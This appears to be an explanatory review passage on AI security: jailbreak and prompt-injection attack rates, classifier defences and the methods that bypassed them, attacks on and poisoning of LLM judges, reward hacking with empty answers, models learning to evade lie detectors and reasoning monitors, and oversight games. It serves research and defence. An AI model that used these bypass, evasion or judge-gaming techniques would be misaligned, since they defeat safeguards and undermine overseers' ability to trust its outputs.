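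Newer models also look safer in fixed tests than in longer ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. When attackers had 15 rounds and could adapt to the agent's replies, between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded. Some of this increase comes from having more tries. Even without adapting, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time.

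Attack success rates also varied widely between scenarios, and a real attacker would look for the scenarios where attacks succeed most often. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

The defence did better in an informal public challenge that Willison describes. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.05%, but that figure covers only the kinds of email people thought to send.

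### Anthropic's guards and what broke them

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that each get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject. They reason that a person without expertise who wants to build a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so a single answer helps little.

They invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to \$15,000 for a method that could get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a likely range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some participants did get harmful information.

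This early version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the early version, so the evidence for the later one comes mainly from automated tests.

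In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways past a system of this type, which checks requests and replies separately. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and has the main model put them together. The other gets the model to reply in a code or metaphor that looks harmless when read without the request. Both tend to make the main model perform worse. One such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. But Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less under jailbreaks, so this drop in performance offers little protection.

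The remedy was an exchange classifier, a guard that reads the reply together with the request. It needed 50% more computation than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller guard in front of it. Many false alarms from the small guard are acceptable because it passes suspicious exchanges to the larger guard instead of refusing them.

In the final version, a linear probe takes the place of the small guard. A language model computes thousands of internal values for every token, and the probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

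$$z_t=w\cdot\psi_t+b,$$

where $\psi_t$ holds the values from all layers at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ come from training. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

The probe has to score every token as it appears, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the score for this shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and give each position $t$ a weight in the loss proportional to $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 1. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, the last gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score with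 little penalty, even in a harmful exchange, while a confident false alarm adds heavily to the loss.

When the probe's score is high, the larger guard also scores the exchange and the system combines the two:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}.$$

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with jailbreak attempts, the errors of the probe and a separate guard were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate guards. This may be because a disguise that hides a request's meaning from a separate guard usually can't hide it from the main model, which has to understand the request to answer it.

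The table compares the four systems in tests by paid attackers. A serious breach is a method that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Methods that answered all eight | Computation (separate checks = 100) | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
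| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, so the final system's single breach could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between tests, and the systems protected different Claude models.

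Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two guards, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the zero in that row means only that the paid participants didn't find one.

### The price of a jailbreak

If someone can eventually break every defence, the cost of doing so matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated that cost in July 2026 for leading models from four companies. The team is mainly from FAR.AI, the non-profit whose argument about vulnerable helper models came up earlier.

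The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play frames, false claims of authority and text encodings, mostly from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker, using 360 harmful requests across five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

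To save money, they first tried each combination on a few requests and ran the full set only on those that did well. If a share $q$ of random combinations is universal and testing one costs $c$ on average, finding a universal jailbreak costs about

$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

With invented figures of \$5 per test and 1 success in 50 tests, each success costs \$250 on average. The actual calculation also corrects for combinations that are nearly the same.

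| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than \$14,000 |

The \$14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For cyber requests alone, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost only \$24. The ranking seems reliable because the differences are so large. Three automatic graders had to agree before a reply counted as a success. On 600 replies that people labelled by hand, the graders counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the number counted. F5 Labs (2026), a security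 research group, also found a wide spread in its own July ranking, with scores of 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16 for Grok 4.3.

Zero successes in a thousand random attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, which could still mean 300,000 working attacks among 100 million combinations. The team also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the kind that broke the twelve defences. Fable 5 can still give harmful answers despite its zero. Franco's repeated rewriting worked on about 5% of requests to that model, far below the 75% needed to count as universal here.

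Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't carry over to prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 20.0% success rate for an attacker with 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the jailbreaks on the leaderboard. The rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%, or 0.2% with a single attempt. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a wider range by December 2026 on a public tracker run by the security company Gray Swan (2026), from 2.3% within 15 attacks against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against an open Nvidia model. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also does private testing for AI companies.

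Weak safeguards on one model also make the safeguards on others less protective. If several models have similar dangerous abilities, an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can use Grok instead. The attacker only has to jailbreak whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to break.

### How layers, bans and patches raise the cost

Companies that host their own models have defences that no benchmark of a single model includes. They can combine several guards, close the accounts of suspicious users and fix a jailbreak after someone reports it. A simple formula shows how much these can add. Let each attempt cost $c$ and succeed with probability $p$, and let it get the attacker's account closed with probability $b$, after which a new account costs $a$. The average cost of a success is

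$$\frac{c+ba}{p}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt costs 10 cents and works 1 time in 1,000. Without bans, a success costs \$100 on average. If 5% of attempts lead to a ban and a new account costs \$50, a success costs \$2,600. Another guard that stops nine out of ten of the remaining successes raises the cost to \$26,000. Rapid patching then gives the attacker less time to use the result. The attacker pays \$260 per day of use if the attack works for 100 days, but \$13,000 per day if the company fixes the problem in two days.

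None of this changes the worst case, because an input that gets past the defenses still exists. The calculation also assumes that the extra guard fails independently of the others. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors together. If an attack transfers between models, an attacker can avoid most bans by developing it on an open model and using the target only at the end. A patch also can't take back a dangerous answer someone has already received.

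Patching also depends on people reporting what they find. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Even they may dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is, and they decide for themselves when to act.

These measures help much less when one model trains against another's verdicts. There is no account to close, so nearly all the protection has to come from a low $p$. A guard that is good enough for a public chatbot may therefore be too weak to serve as a training signal.

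### A draft rating for jailbreaks

Disputes over severity are hard to settle without a common scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first draft of such a scale. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it is meant to give developers a common way to judge attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards and to decide which weaknesses need attention. The draft resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws.

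According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the rating has two halves, severity and likelihood, and four parts that each get a score from 0 to 3:

| Part | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives nothing beyond existing models and tools | Gives abilities close to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
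| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic would rate low even if it were very easy to find, because criminals already sell that service and the jailbreak adds little capability.

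Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026, after an incident in which Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on the date. In the draft's example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, this would have been a serious jailbreak. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

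The Forum's draft also uses a moving baseline, which makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But it means ratings from different years aren't comparable, and a jailbreak's rating can fall because other models have become more dangerous. The leaderboard's dollar figures correspond most closely to ease of discovery and don't measure capability gain, so a \$58 jailbreak isn't necessarily severe. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the rating before then.

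## AI judges under attack and attempts to make them reliable, from 2024

Anyone who writes text for an AI judge to grade can try to influence the result. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on the subject and found attacks at every stage, from the judges' training data to the text they grade. Judges also make mistakes that nobody planned, and training another model against them can reveal those mistakes too.

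### How attacks raise a judge's score

In 2024 Raina and others searched for phrases that raised the scores given by a small open model, then added them to texts graded by larger models, including GPT-3.5. A four-word phrase could get a text the top score regardless of its quality. The attack worked much less well when the judge had to choose the better of two texts. The same phrase then has to push the verdict towards the first text in some comparisons and towards the second in others.

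However, having a judge compare texts is not a reliable defence. In 2024, Shi and others used gradients to write text that, when inserted into an answer, makes a judge prefer it to its competitors. These insertions succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on average against open models, while the best hand-written ones reached about 40%. Insertions developed on Llama-3-8B also worked 79% of the time against GPT-4 and 88% against Claude 3 Sonnet.

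RobustJudge, from 2025, is the widest comparison covered by Al Masoud and colleagues. It tested 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models. An attack that combined several simple tricks succeeded every time against three open models and about 70% of the time against GPT-4o. Judges of translations and other text tasks were easier to fool than judges of mathematics. Changing only the template of the judge's prompt shifted its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a model's result under one template may not hold under another.

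The RobustJudge team also attacked a commercial judge on Alibaba's PAI platform. The judge's defences stopped the usual attacks, but an optimised text followed by a long irrelevant passage raised its average scores from about 1.5 to over 6. The two defences that worked best in the wider test were splitting the text into different tokens and checking it with a separate language model. The first made judges worse at judging honest texts, and the second took a lot of computation.

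Maloyan's PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), tested five judges with an evolutionary search that sends up to 1,000 queries per attack. An attack counted as a success if it changed the score by at least two points or reversed the verdict. The success rate was 42.9% for Claude 3 Opus, 45.7% for GPT-4 and 73.8% for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge. A plain command to ignore the instructions, with no search, worked between 29.8% and 66.7% of the time. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026.

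An attacker who can alter the judge's training data doesn't need to search for text that fools it. Tong and others found in 2025 that poisoning 1% of the data could triple the score the judge gave the attacker's own model. The poisoned judge gave high scores whenever a text contained a trigger chosen by the attacker.

### Training that rewarded empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across a similar failure without attacking the judge. They were using reinforcement learning to train a language model on questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and marked the response as right or wrong. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped answering the questions and wrote only a heading or a generic opening line, which the judge kept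 marking as right.

They then gave a range of judges ten empty responses on five sets of questions. Each response was a blank space, a punctuation mark or a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The table shows how often the judges accepted them. The last column gives the judges' agreement with people on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

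| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for any response and question set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
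| The same, with empty responses added to its training | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The usual check, which measures a judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses, could not have revealed this because ordinary responses are not empty. Reinforcement learning revealed it because the model being trained could try any response and was rewarded for any that the judge accepted.

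Larger judges were not consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses, but its judgments rarely matched people's. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did best overall, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty responses. One explanation is that a large judge solves the question itself and accepts the response because its own solution matches the correct answer, without properly reading the response.

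One way to test this explanation is to remove the question from the judge's prompt. Doing so reduced the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. The explanation therefore fits mathematics well but leaves most of the error on the general questions unexplained. Removing the question is also impractical when the judge needs it to understand the answer.

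A flawed rubric, the written criteria a judge applies, can harm training in a less obvious way. Ding and others (2026), whose work Al Masoud and colleagues describe, used an automatic search to make small edits to a rubric. The judge still did well on a standard benchmark, but on other questions its accuracy fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. When the researchers trained a model on this judge's preferences, its win rate against a model based on the original rubric dropped to about 40%. Independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics as better written than the original, so careful reading would probably not have caught the problem.

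OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read a model's reasoning, mostly in adversarial evaluations.

### Judges that decide whether a jailbreak worked

Most published attack success rates depend on a judge that decides which replies are harmful. The developers of these judges usually report high agreement with people, but they measure it on a fixed set of replies. An attack can produce replies that look quite different from these, such as garbled text or a refusal mixed with fragments of an answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), later an ICML 2026 poster, tested whether the agreement holds for such replies.

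The researchers worked as follows:

1. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks ranged from simply repeating the request to suffix searches.
2. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored every reply, and they kept those it flagged as harmful.
3. People rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more, meaning at least partial compliance, counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not work in practice.
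4. Four other judges, all from 2024, then classified the same replies.

People found only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and distribution of ratings support this reading.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did little better than chance on average. For example, the judge released with HarmBench was right on about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

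A stricter or more lenient threshold would not have solved the problem. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

The "coin flip" of the title applies only to replies that another judge had already flagged. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge classifies correctly. If it gets half of the other 100 right, its overall accuracy is still 95%. A judge can therefore have high overall agreement and still perform near chance on the hard cases. But an attack's success rate depends mostly on the hard cases, because plain refusals don't count as successes. The study also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, so it measures errors in only one direction.

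False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a model that never complies would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 independent attempts at each. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

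One of the five attacks uses a judge's score to guide its suffix search, much as reinforcement learning uses a reward model, so it can exploit the judge more directly. People did not find the replies consistently more harmful as the searches in the study went on, so some of the effort probably went into replies that only looked harmful to a judge.

These results cast doubt on many published comparisons. The attack success rates for R2D2, for instance, come from the same HarmBench judge. A defence that changes a model's style of refusal could appear stronger or weaker without changing how much help an attacker gets. Some figures are less affected. Timm and colleagues checked the graders for their leaderboard of jailbreak costs against human judgements and found few false successes. A judge needs this kind of check on the replies it will grade.

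*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are actually harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged replies will include at least one harmful reply about 92% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. The researchers also selected the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This selection makes the test more reliable but leaves out the requests whose harm is hardest to recognise.

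### Training the judge on its own errors

The most direct remedy is to train the judge on adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 responses labelled right or wrong. For 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to the problem and kept only its first sentence. An opening sentence, such as a restatement of the problem, is almost never a full answer, so they could label all 20,000 as wrong without having anyone check them. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on the combined data produced the judge in the last row of the table.

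The retrained judge accepted almost none of the empty responses, though none had appeared in its training, and it agreed with people about as well as before. Most of the improvement came from training the model specifically to judge. Fine-tuning the same model on the original 160,000 examples had already reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the extra examples reduced it to 0.1%. The extra examples helped most in the worst case, where they reduced the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

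The test also used ten fixed responses that resemble the added examples. A search aimed at the retrained judge would be a much harder test, since adaptive attacks have broken defences that passed fixed tests. Zhao and colleagues showed that new empty responses are easy to find by searching for phrases similar to known ones, so a list of banned phrases would not be enough. They leave open whether a judge also gives undeserved credit when a solution ends with phrases that suggest careful checking.

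This remedy was practical because empty responses can be labeled wrong without anyone reading them. Other errors are harder to label. An expert has to check a long proof to find one false step, and the developer must first suspect that the judge accepts such proofs.

### Why shared errors weaken a committee

A committee is a group of judges that decides by majority vote. In Maloyan's tests, committees of different models reduced the success rate of the evolutionary search more than any other defence.

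| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Weakest single judge, no defence | 73.8% |
| Filter for commands hidden in the text | 63.7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 58.4% |
| Several filters combined | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

Comparing the committees with the weakest single judge makes their advantage look larger. Claude 3 Opus alone had a rate of 42.9%, which is not clearly different from the three-model committee's rate, given a margin of error of about seven points on each figure. The larger committees did clearly better than any single judge, but seven models need about seven times as much computation as one.

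How much a committee helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of seven judges passes a bad output 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four of them are wrong together is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{7-k}\approx0.3\%.$$

If all seven judges are identical, they pass the same bad outputs, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just as a single judge would be.

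Real committees fall between these two cases, and even a little overlap in errors makes the majority much less reliable. Suppose 2% of bad outputs fool all seven judges, and each judge also makes independent errors that bring its total to 10%. The majority is then wrong about 2.1% of the time, almost eight times as often as with fully independent errors. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 2%. Training against the committee raises the rate further, because it selects for outputs that score well and will tend to find the 2% that fool every judge.

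*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how much the four jailbreak judges' errors overlap. The researchers took the replies that three judges had all misclassified and checked the fourth judge's accuracy on them. If errors were independent, that accuracy should have stayed the same. For three of the judges, it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Requiring four out of five judges to agree, as Franco did, therefore removes only the errors that the judges don't share.

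Asking the same model several times is an even weaker form of committee. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, it accepted 40.4% of empty responses, up from 12.6%. The rate for the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it can't show which of them made the smaller model worse, but voting clearly did not remove the error.

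Maloyan's committees resisted attacks better than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. Attacks fooled the five judges he tested individually about 59% of the time on average. With independent errors, an attack would win over a majority of five such judges about 66% of the time, rather than the observed 27%. He suggests that an attack developed on one model transfers only partly to others, so the rest of the committee can outvote the judge it fools. That seems plausible, but the protection may be limited in training, where a system rewarded by the committee's joint verdict would learn to fool a majority rather than just one member.

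### Fresh labels, held-out judges and early stopping

New human labels can correct errors that all the judges share, provided that people recognise them. Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the judge on new labels reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. People should first label the outputs that the judge scores highly, because training moves the system towards them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged replies and found thousands of errors. A random sample would have shown such errors far less often, because most of it would have been plain refusals.

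People also make mistakes. The researchers hired outside raters, who had to pass a short test, to provide 4,272 of the study's labels. When the researchers checked 90 of these labels, they agreed with 95%. Occasional random errors like these do little damage to a judge's training, but errors that depend on the content, such as trusting any answer that cites sources, would teach the judge the same habit.

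A held-out judge takes no part in training and only measures the result. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score falls, the system is probably exploiting the training judge. This check takes little effort and can catch flaws peculiar to one judge, such as Qwen2.5 72B accepting empty responses. But judges share many errors, so a stable held-out score doesn't prove that quality is stable. The held-out judge also becomes less independent each time a developer uses its scores to decide which version to keep.

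Limiting optimisation works even when nobody knows the judge's errors. In the run that collapsed, the trained model's KL divergence from the original rose sharply as its responses got shorter. An automatic limit on either quantity would have stopped the run. But an exploit that doesn't change the length or general style of answers may not trigger either limit, and stopping early also loses some real improvement.

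### Debate and lie detectors

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and others tested whether debate helps a judge choose the right answer. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

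The debaters could back their claims with quotations, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. That gives an honest debater an advantage it may not have in a dispute about a long proof or a moral question. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024) found that debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read. On other tasks, the results were mixed when debate was compared with a judge answering the question alone. Debate also leaves the judge open to the attacks described above, because the judge reads text written by each debater.

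A lie detector looks for signs of dishonesty in the values a model computes internally, which a persuasive answer does not necessarily change. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave added a lie detector to the stage at which raters compare answers, to see whether the trained model would become honest or keep lying in ways the detector misses.

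Whether models became honest or learned to evade the lie detector depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out new answers as it learns, some models evaded the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Models became honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies or if a strong penalty kept them close to the original model. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, deception stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy.

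The difference makes sense if a model has to discover how to evade the detector. A model that learns from fixed examples has few chances to find a lie that the detector misses, while one that produces its own answers can find such a lie and be rewarded for repeating it. So a lie detector is safer to use in training when it is accurate and the model's search is limited. Training against the detector also makes it less useful for checking the finished model later.

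### What oversight games can measure

Researchers can't yet test whether these remedies would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and others tried to extrapolate from games in which one model tries to deceive and another tries to catch it. The four main games were a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a backdoor hidden in code, and a war-planning exercise.

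They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the deceiver's score is $\Delta$ points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{\Delta/400}},$$

which is 50% for equal players and 9% for a gap of 400 points. A model's score in a given game depends on its general ability. It stays flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rises in a roughly straight line, and flattens again once more ability no longer helps. If ability helps the overseer more than the deceiver, supervision gets easier as models improve. If the deceiver gains more, it gets harder.

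Engels and others then considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the total gap is 400 points and the overseer has a hypothetical head start of 400 points at each step. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, while three equal steps succeed 56% of the time together. For a general gap of 400 points in the actual games, the best chains succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors and 9.4% in the war-planning exercise.

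These percentages are predictions about particular games, whose rules may favour one side. A real overseer could demand simpler code, run extra tests or refuse to proceed, and any of these could change its chance of success. The comparison between games is more informative than the exact rates because it suggests that how supervision is organised can matter as much as the gap in ability.

An Elo score also treats strength as a single number, which can fail badly, as the attack on KataGo shows. The adversary beat KataGo almost every time but lost to amateurs, so no set of Elo scores could describe all three players. Training a model against a fixed overseer is a search for this kind of exception. A curve fitted to games between models that have not trained against each other may therefore overestimate how well an overseer would withstand such training.

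In one experiment, researchers trained models on a word game under overseers with deliberate flaws. Because the researchers knew each flaw, they could see whether the trained model exploited it and whether a given form of oversight prevented that. With an ordinary judge, they could miss an exploit for the same reason the judge does.

A planted flaw is also simpler than most real ones. If an overseer ignores one kind of wrong word in a clue, for example, anyone with the rules can confirm the error in seconds. A method of oversight that fails on such a simple flaw is unlikely to work on harder tasks. Success would show that the method works on flaws of that kind in a game with clear rules, but not whether it works when neither the overseer nor the researchers can tell a good answer from a bad one.
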